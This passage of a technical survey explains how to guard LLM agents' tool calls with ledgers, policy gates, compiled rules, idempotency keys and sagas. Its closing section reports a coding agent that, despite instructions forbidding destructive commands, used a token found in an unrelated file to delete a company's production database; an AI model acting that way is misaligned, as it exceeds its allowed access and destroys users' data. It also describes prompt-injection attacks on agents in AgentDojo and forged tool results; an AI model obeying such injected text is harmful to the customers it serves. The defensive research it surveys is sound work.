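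### Keeping facts outside the conversation

Reddy and colleagues tested gates that read the benchmark's database directly. A travel company usually can't read an airline's database and sees only what the airline's tools return. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a gate that uses those results.

LedgerAgent keeps a ledger, a structured store of facts that ordinary code fills in. When a tool that reads data returns a record, the code saves it at a fixed address, such as `orders.1234`. The model receives the ledger before each step, and the gate checks proposed changes against it. Text from the customer never enters the ledger. Varda's forged payment would not appear there, however closely it resembled a tool result, because no payment tool returned it.

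After a change, the ledger doesn't show the new state until the agent reads the record again. The ledger can still be out of date if someone else has changed the record since the agent last read it.

The gate has 28 rules: 10 for airline tasks, 12 for retail and 6 for telecom. It can allow a call, block it, or send it back for revision. In one retail run, a customer wanted $989.70 for a returned tablet refunded to a Mastercard. The agent agreed, which the gate couldn't prevent because it only checks calls. After the customer confirmed, the agent tried to issue the refund. The ledger showed that the order had been paid for with a gift card, so the gate sent the call back with this reason. The agent explained the problem, the customer grumbled but accepted the refund to the gift card, and it went through.

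LedgerAgent's rule for this case is closer to the written policy than Agent-C's. It requires the original payment method or a gift card already in the customer's profile.

Uddin and colleagues ran each task four times. The table gives the average success rate without and with LedgerAgent:

| Domain | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 69.0% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.5% → 63.0% |
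| Retail | 57.5% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 33.6% → 58.1% |
| Telecom | 90.8% → 76.5% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 81.8% → 74.8% |
| Telehealth | 15.0% → 25.0% | 20.0% → 27.5% | 18.8% → 28.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which they tested only on airline and retail tasks, gained 12.2 and 15.5 points on average.

Much of this improvement probably comes from the ledger, not the gate. All three models improved in telehealth, which has no gate rules, though it also has only 20 tasks. Retail results also improved strongly, and Reddy and colleagues found that a gate alone added nothing there.

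Telecom results got worse for all three models. The customer can also change the shared data in these tasks, so an outdated ledger is one possible cause. But 98.7% of the telecom failures with LedgerAgent came from actions the agent should have taken and didn't, so it may have become too passive.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also stores a tool's result only if the result passes a separate test. For example, a payment result without an amount would not be stored, so a later booking could not rely on it.

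### A gate or a check inside the service

The main advantage of a gate is that the travel company can change its rules without waiting for the airline. A gate can also need little code. LEANGUARD's policies for three τ²-bench domains contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines, but people had to review and correct every rule.

A check inside the service also covers the airline's website and other agencies' agents. This matters more to the airline than to the travel company, which mainly wants to stop its own agent from booking unpaid flights. But the travel company has to trust the airline's developers to include the check. Adam and colleagues warn that tool developers may leave protections out, so they keep the policy decision on the client's side.

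A gate also can't close the gap between check and write, which only the service or its database can do.

When the gate and the service both contain a rule, one copy can change without the other. If the airline extends free cancellation from 24 to 48 hours and nobody updates the gate, the gate will keep blocking cancellations that the airline now permits. The blocked calls never reach the airline, so its logs show nothing unusual, and the travel company may learn of the problem only from annoyed customers. If the airline shortens the period instead, the gate will let forbidden cancellations through. A self-enforcing tool would then return errors that reveal the mismatch, but a permissive tool would carry out the cancellations. The bug in the retail gate was a small mismatch of this kind, although there the two copies had differed from the start.

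A team can find rules that are too strict by first running a new gate in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. Once the gate starts blocking calls, the team has to keep reviewing a sample of the rejected ones. Reddy and colleagues advise leaving out the gate where a tool already enforces the rule. In the travel agent's case, book_flight checks the offer's expiry but not the payment, so the payment needs a gate and the expiry doesn't.

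## Turning a written policy into checks

To build the payment gate, someone has to turn a sentence of the agency's policy into code. The agency probably wrote that sentence for staff, who, unlike a program, can fill in what it leaves out and ask a manager when it doesn't fit the case. If the translation is wrong, the gate will make the same mistake on every call.

If a policy check misses a mistake, the tool it guards may not catch it either. The airline policy in τ²-bench includes two warnings that the booking interface doesn't check the cancellation rules, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026).

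Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, which becomes slow when a policy is hundreds of lines long. Several groups now have a language model draft the rules before the agent starts work, then enforce them with ordinary code.

### From a sentence to a rule

*NOMOS* describes a compiler, a program that translates a written policy into rules for a gate. One sentence in the airline policy is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The compiler handles it in four steps:

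1. A program splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. A language model reads the clause and proposes a candidate rule, which is to block the tool update_reservation_flights when the cabin is basic economy. The model can't write its own code. It chooses a condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared and names the tools the rule should cover. It does this five times because its answers vary, and only rules that a majority of the runs produce survive.
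3. Another program compares the candidate with the tools' schemas. It confirms that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that the tool takes the reservation number the condition needs. It also looks for other rules that demand the opposite.
4. The compiler writes out the finished rule together with the sentence it came from.

The result is a short record:

```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
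type:       FORBIDDEN
tools:      update_reservation_flights
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

This rule is easy to read and check, but it blocks too much. The same tool changes both flights and cabins, and another clause of the policy lets a basic economy passenger upgrade the cabin if the flights stay the same. The researchers examined a sample of calls that the gate would have refused. In the sample, all 15 calls this rule would have stopped were attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four were legitimate.

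Comparing the rule with the schemas can't reveal this error, because the rule is a fair translation of the sentence it came from and the exception appears elsewhere. The researchers had also written a set of airline rules by hand, and their version of this rule had the same error.

### When a fact is missing

A NOMOS rule has one of two types. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks a call until its condition is true. For the travel agent, a developer could write the payment rule either way:

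```
FORBIDDEN     book_flight   while payment_declined
PRECONDITION  book_flight   until payment_approved
```

The two rules give the same result for any payment that the provider has approved or declined. But an invented payment number has no record, so it is neither approved nor declined. The FORBIDDEN rule then lets the booking through, while the PRECONDITION rule blocks it. For this reason, the compiler uses preconditions by default for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

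The gate accepts facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages, not from anything the agent writes. If the agent reads on a web page that the customer has approved a transfer and repeats this, the gate still has no approval on record. As with LedgerAgent, a forged payment result in the chat couldn't satisfy a condition checked against the payment tool's actual results.

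A customer's "yes" is a fact of this kind, and it covers only one attempt at a change. In one airline run, the customer confirmed a booking, but the booking call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate blocked the second call, so the agent apologised and passed the customer to a person. This was inconvenient, since the customer had agreed to the flight only moments earlier. The stated reason for the block is that an agent retrying on its own can drift away from what the customer approved. A less strict gate could tie the confirmation to the exact arguments and allow an identical retry, provided the first attempt had definitely changed nothing.

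### Rules that could never work

The model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy, and the compiler reduced these to 10 and 5. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, because each policy went through the model five times. But 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates had structural defects, meaning that they named real tools but couldn't work properly as written:

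| Defect | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule blocks a tool that is needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
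| Total | 29 | 7 |

The worst of these came from a sensible sentence in the retail policy, which tells the agent to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation by finding their user number from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. A travel agency would get the same deadlock from "take payment before doing anything else" if the rule also blocked the payment tool.

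The compiler finds such defects by comparing lists of names. For each condition, a person has recorded which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it uses. If a tool that can satisfy the condition is also on the list of blocked tools, the rule is a deadlock. The comparison takes milliseconds and doesn't require another model.

With all of these checks switched off, the compiler turned a fixed pool of candidates into 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. Using a stronger model for the extraction didn't remove the problem. One of the most capable models then available proposed an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool. The rule would have refused every call to all 14 tools.

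The compiler checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs. It also can't restore a clause that the model overlooks, so the gate doesn't enforce that clause, and no error message appears. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

### A billing rule that was backwards

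The telecom policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending the customer a payment request. During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check because the tool existed, the condition was on the list and the arguments fitted.

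The researchers caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed the task, and counting how many calls each rule would have refused. The billing rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. They therefore dropped the rule for payment requests and kept it for phone lines.

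This test is easy to run for a company that already has transcripts, but the evidence for it comes from a single defect. The researchers set the warning level at 90% of calls refused after seeing that the defective rule refused 96%. On the airline tasks, the confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 bookings (83%) in successful runs, which is below the warning level. Someone has to read such cases, because a high refusal rate can mean either that the rule is wrong or that the old agent often skipped a required step. The replay also can't detect missing rules.

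### What the compiled rules changed

The main test used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, with gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the agent. The researchers counted violations with their separate, hand-written rules:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline changes that broke the policy | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail changes that broke the policy | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
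| Airline tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The retail result is more convincing than the airline result because the agent made nearly as many changes as before, and far fewer of them broke a rule. In the airline tasks, it made only a third as many changes as before, so part of the improvement came from making fewer changes.

This also makes the higher airline success rate hard to interpret. The averages that Kang and colleagues reported for the same 50 tasks imply that the agent should refuse in about 24 of them, so an agent that never changed anything might pass close to half. In a repeat of the airline test with Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made just 28 changes in 250 runs. The gate certainly prevented harm in both tests, but it is much less clear whether it helped either agent complete the bookings and changes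 that customers were entitled to.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 concerned two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go, and the hand-written gates in Agent-C and LedgerAgent both check this limit.

NOMOS is a preprint by three employees of Corners, a company that is keeping the compiler and the gate private. They have published every rule they enforced and the policies they wrote themselves, so outsiders can inspect the translations but can't reproduce them.

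### Payees who appear only in a document

The researchers also tested the gate against prompt injection with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the files, messages and web pages an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote and compiled a one-page policy for each of its four areas. One banking rule allows payments only to someone the customer has named in the conversation or has dealt with before.

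| Area | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In the banking runs, the model still tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 122 of 288 cases, and the gate blocked the call each time. However, an injected payment to a payee already in the account's history can still pass.

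Success on ordinary banking tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points, which could be chance with only 16 different tasks. But one of the lost tasks shows a real conflict. The customer asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt", and the account number appears only in that file. In the attacked version of the task, the attacker's account number is in the file too. The gate refuses both payments because the customer never named either payee.

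Most useful work on Slack requires the agent to act on what it reads. A typical request is to summarise an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team, so the agent has to open a link it found in a message. An attacker also wants the agent to open links and contact people it finds by reading, so a rule that blocks the attack also blocks the ordinary request. With that rule in place, the agent completed only about one in seven ordinary tasks.

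An earlier version of the Slack rules was accidentally much less strict. One FORBIDDEN rule checked an argument called "recipient", which most of the Slack tools it applied to don't have, so it never blocked those tools. With that version, the agent completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Fixing the rule stopped the attacks but also prevented the agent from completing most ordinary tasks.

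These losses may be larger than they would be in a real service, because AgentDojo's customers give one instruction and never reply. A bank could show its customer the account number from the bill and ask whether to pay it. If the customer said yes, they would have approved the payee the agent found. This would add a question, though, and the customer might agree without looking. The travel agent gets most of the important details from the customer anyway, so this kind of rule should cause smaller losses there than on Slack.

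### Permissions written for one request

Rules can also come from sources other than a company policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new set of permissions for each request. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first, the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding permissions to read email and post to Slack.

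A solver then compares the old permissions with the new ones. If the new set only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, a person or a fixed setting decides whether to allow it. For example, if a message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the model may request permission to send email, but the solver will classify this as an addition and the approver can refuse. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

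Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When the competing NOMOS researchers ran Progent on the banking tasks with their own small model, successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but completed ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 came from two requests to pay a bill. A permission based on "pay the bill" can't specify which account should receive the money, because the request doesn't contain the account number.

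Progent could limit Varda to booking one flight for Ana, but it wouldn't require an approved payment for the booking unless someone added that rule. The two approaches therefore work reasonably well together, since company rules cover what must always hold and request-based permissions cover what this customer needs.

### Tests, solvers and proofs

Other groups use more steps to turn a policy into checks. In ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, a model writes checking code for each tool and rewrites it until it passes a set of tests. According to *NOMOS*, the tests come from examples of permitted and forbidden calls that a model also wrote, so the same misunderstanding of the policy can affect both the code and the tests. ToolGuard halved an airline agent's success rate on permitted changes when Kang and colleagues tried it.

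Winston and colleagues (2026) translate tool policies into logical formulas, which a model drafts under a person's guidance. A solver then checks every call against the formulas. *MENTOR* (2026) combines similar formulas with rules about the order of steps in procedural manuals, and also advises the agent on what to do next. A solver suits rules that combine many conditions. It applies formulas reliably, but it cannot detect when a formula omits an exception in the policy.

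A proof can show that code matches a formal specification, but not that the specification matches the written policy. In *interwhen* (2026), a model first writes a formal specification of a policy rule, then writes checking code in Lean with a proof that the code matches the specification. This rules out a class of programming errors. But if the specification wrongly forbids cabin upgrades for basic economy passengers, the code will forbid them too, and the proof will still be valid.

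*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that uses Datalog, a rule language from database research. FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each call, so a rule can block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, and allow one that depends on neither. FORGE guarantees that calls denied by the rules won't run, under the same two conditions as LEANGUARD's guarantee. But the researchers say that when a model translates the policy into Datalog, the translation "carries no formal guarantee."

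They suggest checking that every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one rule in the translation, and that every rule follows from the requirement it is meant to express. The first check would catch a forgotten clause, and the second would catch an invented rule. The basic economy rule would probably pass both, since it has a source sentence and follows from it.

FORGE is also one of the few systems with results for stronger models. With Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as agents, it raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced completed ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. The loss of useful work in NOMOS's tests is therefore not limited to one company's rules.

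### Checking the plan before it starts

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent first write a plan in a small formal language with steps and branches, to help it find a permitted way to finish its task. In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The agent's plan looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is less than a day old. The policy also requires the agent to check that no flight in the reservation has departed, so the verifier Dafny rejects the plan before any tool runs. The agent then gets a description of the fault and repairs the plan.

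A verifier can also check rules about what must happen after a call. Agent-C couldn't force an agent to send a receipt after charging a card, but a verifier can reject any plan with a path that charges the card and ends without sending one.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call against the same specifications. SOTERIA raised the share of airline tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without a violation from 52.0% to 88.0%, and raised the cost per task from about 32 to 80 cents. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying plans alone reduced violations from 13 to 10, and only the monitor brought them to zero.

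SOTERIA had no violations with any model, but its evaluation, like Agent-C's, checked for violations of the same rules the system enforces. A model drafted the specifications and people corrected them, which took a few hours for each area. The researchers were still fixing wrong specifications and adding missing ones when they audited the results.

### Rules published with the tool

All of these systems start with a policy and add checks in front of somebody else's tool. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, proposes that the owner of the tool should publish its rules in a form that software can run. His example is a payment tool whose specification contains these conditions, slightly simplified here:

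```
requires 0 < amount
requires amount <= PAYMENT_LIMIT
         OR events contains Approve(payee, amount)
```

A payment above the limit needs an earlier approval for the same payee and amount. The approval has to be in an event log that only the surrounding software can write to, so an agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming the customer agreed. Developers can use the same text as documentation, as a source of tests and as a check on each call. If the program that calls the tool is written in Marron's own language, Bosque, another tool can search before the program runs for small inputs that would break a condition.

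Marron notes that the example still allows a double payment, because the approval stays in the log and satisfies the condition again next time. NOMOS avoids this by using up the confirmation, and a database can do the same with a unique constraint on the approval's number. Marron's paper describes a design and doesn't measure how agents behave with it.

The routes differ mainly in where the rules come from and how much of the work is left to people:

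| Route | Source of the rules | What it guarantees | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOMOS | A model reads the company's policy | Each rule is free of the listed structural defects | A person must prepare the list of conditions |
| Progent | A model reads the user's request | Permissions don't grow without approval | Model calls during every task |
| ToolGuard | A model writes code from the policy | The code passes its tests | Repeated model calls while writing the code |
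| Winston and colleagues | A model and a person translate the policy | Each call satisfies the formulas | Human guidance, and a solver run on every call |
| FORGE | A person or a model writes Datalog | A denied call never runs, if FORGE sees every call and the facts are right | Review of the translation |
| SOTERIA | A model drafts and a person corrects | No call breaks the specifications | A few hours for each area, and higher running costs on conversations |
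| Executable specification | The tool's owner writes it | Each checked call meets the published conditions | The owner must write and maintain it |

A small travel agency with a short policy is probably best off writing the few payment rules by hand and testing them on old conversations. Automatic translation makes more sense when a policy is long and changes often, but someone who knows the policy still has to read the resulting rules. That review should include pairs of clauses, because a reviewer who compares each rule only with the sentence it came from will miss the basic economy error.

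### Which clauses stored data can decide

Some clauses can't become reliable checks at all. Sankar and colleagues translated only the part of each τ²-bench policy that a program can enforce on tool calls, and two of their retail rules came out stricter than the original. The airline policy shows how much the clauses vary:

| Clause | What a program needs to decide it |
| --- | --- |
| A reservation has at most five passengers | The call |
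| The payment method must already be in the customer's profile | The call and the profile |
| A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking | The booking record and a clock |
| The customer must say yes before any change | A trustworthy record of the yes |
| The agent must list the details before asking for that yes | An interpretation of the conversation |
| With insurance, a customer may cancel for a covered reason | The insurance record, and the truth about the reason |

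Only part of the last clause can be checked against the database, which shows whether the customer bought insurance but not why they are cancelling. FORGE's airline rules extract the customer's stated reason from the conversation and use it as a fact. The gate can then refuse customers who give a reason the insurance doesn't cover, but a customer who knows the policy can falsely claim to be ill.

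A language model can read the conversation and interpret such clauses, as the verifier in *PolicyGuard* does, but it is a poor substitute for code on the other clauses. The NOMOS researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 changes that their hand-written rules had already classified. The two disagreed on 77. The stored facts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these cases, while the rules were wrong in 3. For example, the model judged four bookings too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule although the customers had made them 23 hours earlier. Using a model is also slower. When the researchers built their own version of PolicyGuard's verifier, airline runs took 74% longer than with the compiled rules, and the agent was about equally successful.

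Most of the other disagreements, 43 of them, were about what the policy means. The most common was whether one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together. NOMOS's rules require a new confirmation for each change. If a single "yes" is enough, the share of retail changes that broke the policy when there was no gate falls from 30.8% to 13.6%. The company that wrote the policy has to settle this question, because neither a better model nor a proof can. Translating the policy into code at least forces the company to notice the question.

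A decision that requires judgement can also be recorded as data for a tool to check. Suppose the travel agency waives its change fee after a death in the family. No database can confirm the death, and the agency wouldn't want its agent to believe everyone who mentions one. A member of staff could review the evidence and record an approval for one booking and one amount. The tool that waives the fee would then check for that approval, just as book_flight checks for a payment. If the agency lets a model decide on small fees, some customers may get waivers by lying, but fixed limits on each waiver and on the daily total would cap the loss.

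## Retries, half-finished work and deletions

Gates, argument checks and constraints determine whether a call may run. They don't help an agent that can't tell whether its last call ran, and such an agent will often retry it.

### The second charge

Suppose Ana agrees to pay $602.24 for offer 3152fa28, and the agent calls a tool that charges her card. The payment provider takes the money, but the connection drops before the reply gets back:

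| Time | At the agent | In the provider's ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | Sends the charge | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:01 | Waits | First payment of $602.24, approved |
| 10:00:30 | Gets a timeout error | First payment |
| 10:00:34 | Sends the charge again | First payment |
| 10:00:35 | Gets the reply "approved" | Two payments, $1,204.48 in total |

The agent then books with the second payment, which passes every check in book_flight. The first payment stays in the ledger without a ticket. The invariant "every ticket has one approved payment" is still true, because it allows a payment without a ticket.

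An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting Ana's seat to 14C is idempotent, and charging her card isn't. An idempotency key, a unique label on the request, lets a server carry out a charge only once even if the request arrives twice. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common form for such keys on the web. Their proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, and this version expired in April 2026, but Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and other payment companies already have their own versions of the mechanism. The draft recommends these responses:

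| What arrives | What the server should do |
| --- | --- |
| A new key | Carry out the request and save the result |
| A known key with the same contents, after the first request has finished | Return the saved result |
| A known key while the first request is still running | Return a conflict error |
| A known key with different contents | Return an error |
| No key, where the service requires one | Return an error |

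With a key, the agent's second request at 10:00:34 would have returned the result of the first, and Ana would have paid once. To detect changed contents, the server can store a checksum or other fingerprint of the request next to the key. Jena and Dalal also advise servers to combine the key with something they know about the client when they look up a saved result. Otherwise, one customer could guess another's key and receive that customer's reply.

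### Who makes the key

The client generates the key, and in an agent, where the client includes both a model and a harness, this should be the harness's job. Suppose the charging tool has an argument called "key", described as a unique string, and the model fills it in. When the model retries the call after the timeout, it follows the description and writes a new unique string. The provider receives two requests with different keys and charges the card twice.

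A model can also make the opposite mistake and reuse a key when it needs a new one. If Ana later buys a second, identical ticket for a colleague and the model copies the old key from the conversation, the provider may return the old approval without charging her. The check for reused payments in book_flight would then refuse the second ticket, which at least makes the mistake visible.

The harness can avoid both problems by creating a random key when Ana confirms the purchase and saving it with the order before the first attempt:

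```python
order = new_order(offer, customer, charge_key=random_key())
save(order)

def charge_card(order_number):     # the tool the model calls
    order = load(order_number)
    return provider.charge(order.price_cents, key=order.charge_key)
```

The model supplies only the order number, and every retry for that order uses the same key, even after a crash. Each confirmation from Ana should allow only one order, because a second order for the same purchase would get a second key. If the provider declines her card and she offers another, the harness needs a new key. The old key would return either the saved decline or an error about the changed request.

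Some systems calculate the key from the request. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, whose experiment is described below, combine the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time into a short code. This needs no stored order, but a retry gets a different key if it falls into the next block of time or if the model has reworded a description. Two genuine purchases with the same contents in one block get the same key, so the server treats the second as a repeat.

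Keys also expire. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says that version 1 of its interface may discard a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and that a repeat after that counts as a new request. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. An agent that times out, waits overnight for the customer and tries again could therefore charge her twice, even if it reuses the same key.

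### True, false or unknown

An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but retrying with it doesn't always show what happened to the first. In version 1 of its API, Stripe returns the saved reply even if it was a server error, so a retry may only return the same error. Version 2 tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated reply. Some services don't accept idempotency keys.

The harness can then check the postcondition, a statement that must be true of the stored data after a call has succeeded. For Ana's charge, it is that the ledger contains an approved payment of $602.24 for her order. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put this check into a wrapper, which is code between the agent and its tools. The check only reads data, so repeating it is safe. After an ambiguous reply such as a timeout, it can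 give three answers:

- **True:** the charge went through, so the wrapper reports success and doesn't retry.
- **False:** the charge didn't go through, so the wrapper sends it again with the same key.
- **Unknown:** the wrapper waits and checks again.

The third answer is necessary because many systems keep several copies of their data and update some of them late. A check that reads an outdated copy will find no payment even though the provider has charged the card. If the check could answer only "true" or "false", it would answer "false", and the wrapper would send the charge again. The developer has to decide when a missing record means that the card was not charged. One reasonable rule is to answer "false" only if the check reads the main copy of the ledger and the original request can no longer be on its way.

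The check must also cover the whole result. A call that records an invoice may create the row and then fail before it writes the amount. Mansoor and colleagues therefore test the invoice number and amount as well as whether the row exists.

Their published algorithm has a weakness when used for payments. It returns "failure" when the permitted attempts run out, even if the last answer was "unknown". An agent that receives "failure" may tell Ana that it hasn't charged her and try again with another card. The wrapper should instead report that the outcome is still unknown and leave the order for a later check or a member of staff.

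The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator, with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite as the agent. In one task the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other it had to enter an invoice and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected timeouts after a call had already reached the server, with a probability of 5%, 20% or 35%, along with smaller numbers of late updates, partial writes and conflicts. There were 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method, or 300 in all. The table compares an agent that retries at once with one that has the wrapper:

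| Task and fault level | Runs with a duplicate action | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer, low | 20% → 0% | 92% → 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% → 16% | 84% → 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% → 20% | 64% → 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% → 16% | 96% → 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% → 20% | 96% → 100% |

Duplicates fell in every row. The paper calls the reduction significant in all settings, but its p-values for the low and medium customer rows are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold (0.0502 and 0.0622). The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. A sensible agent without a wrapper might have checked before retrying.

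The completion scores are a poor guide to safety. At the highest fault level, the agent without the wrapper completed 96% of the invoice tasks but duplicated an action in 76% of the runs. With the wrapper, a fifth of the runs at that level still contained a duplicate. A server that honoured the keys on every write should have prevented most of these duplicates, so the experiment is better evidence for checking than for keys.

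A separate test on the customer task included a version that checked but never retried. It completed about 80% of tasks, with duplicates in 20% of runs. Checking and then retrying completed 72%, with duplicates in 28%, and retrying blindly completed 58%, with duplicates in 42%. The difference between the first two may be noise, but the test provides no evidence that the retries helped. For a payment, stopping after an inconclusive check is usually the better choice, since a late ticket is easier to fix than a second charge.

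### Charge, book, refund

If an airline runs the bookings and another company runs the payments, no database transaction can cover both. For a moment, Ana has paid but has no ticket. If the booking then fails, the agency has to compensate, which means reversing the completed charge with a later action, here a refund.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a general scheme for this in 1987 and called it a saga. Each step has a compensating step:

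```
T1  charge the card      C1  refund the charge
T2  book the flight      C2  cancel the ticket
T3  book the hotel       C3  cancel the room
```

If step 3 fails, the system runs C2 and then C1. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this scheme to agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget and five bookings: a flight out, a hotel, a train, another hotel and a flight home. Language models plan the trip and the customer chooses an itinerary. The system then turns the itinerary into a fixed sequence of bookings, each paired with a step to cancel it. If a booking fails, the system cancels any bookings it has to and sends the models an error report. The models revise the affected part of the trip, and the customer approves the new plan before the system books anything else.

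Cancelling a booking requires information that the model may have lost by then, so the system stores it outside the conversation. It logs the inputs and results of each step, confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation deadlines and the reasons for each choice. It also records which bookings depend on which others. If the train to Cologne is cancelled, for example, it can work out that the Cologne hotel is affected and the Berlin hotel isn't.

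Chang and Geng's March 2025 experiments used planning puzzles about a family dinner and a wedding, not bookings or refunds. In the wedding puzzle, a driver called Pat reaches the airport at 12:40, and news of a traffic jam arrives at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had Pat setting out for the airport at 1:05, as if the first drive hadn't happened. An agent that loses track of a completed charge in the same way will charge the customer again. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but the log takes little effort to keep and doesn't depend on the model's memory.

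Compensation rarely puts everything back as it was. Chang and Geng's flight cancellation comes "with applicable fees", so if booking the flight home fails, cancelling Ana's other four bookings could cost her more than booking a pricier flight home. The agent should ask her before cancelling anything. Another customer may also have found the flight full while Ana held a seat that she later gave up.

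The refund step can itself break the payment rule. Suppose the airline issues the ticket but its reply gets lost. If the agency treats the timeout as a failed booking and refunds the charge, Ana has a free ticket, with no attacker involved. The agency should refund her only once it knows that there is no ticket and that the original request can't still produce one. If the airline's records are inconclusive, the agency should wait until they are clear. The refund also needs its own idempotency key, because the reply to the refund request can get lost too.

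Some effects can't be undone. The agency can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the customer may have already read the first one. Once Ana has flown, a refund returns her money, but the airline can no longer sell her seat on that flight to someone else. Steps like these should come last, so the confirmation email goes out after the charge and the booking have both succeeded. A developer can sometimes split a step so that its first part is easy to reverse. For example, many payment providers can place a hold on a card and collect the money later, which lets the agency book the flight in between and release the hold if the booking fails.

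### The deletion at PocketOS

A deletion can't be compensated for unless a copy survives. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request with the volume's number. The volume belonged to the production system. According to Crane,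 the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it made a call, but the request didn't name an environment, so Railway had none to check.

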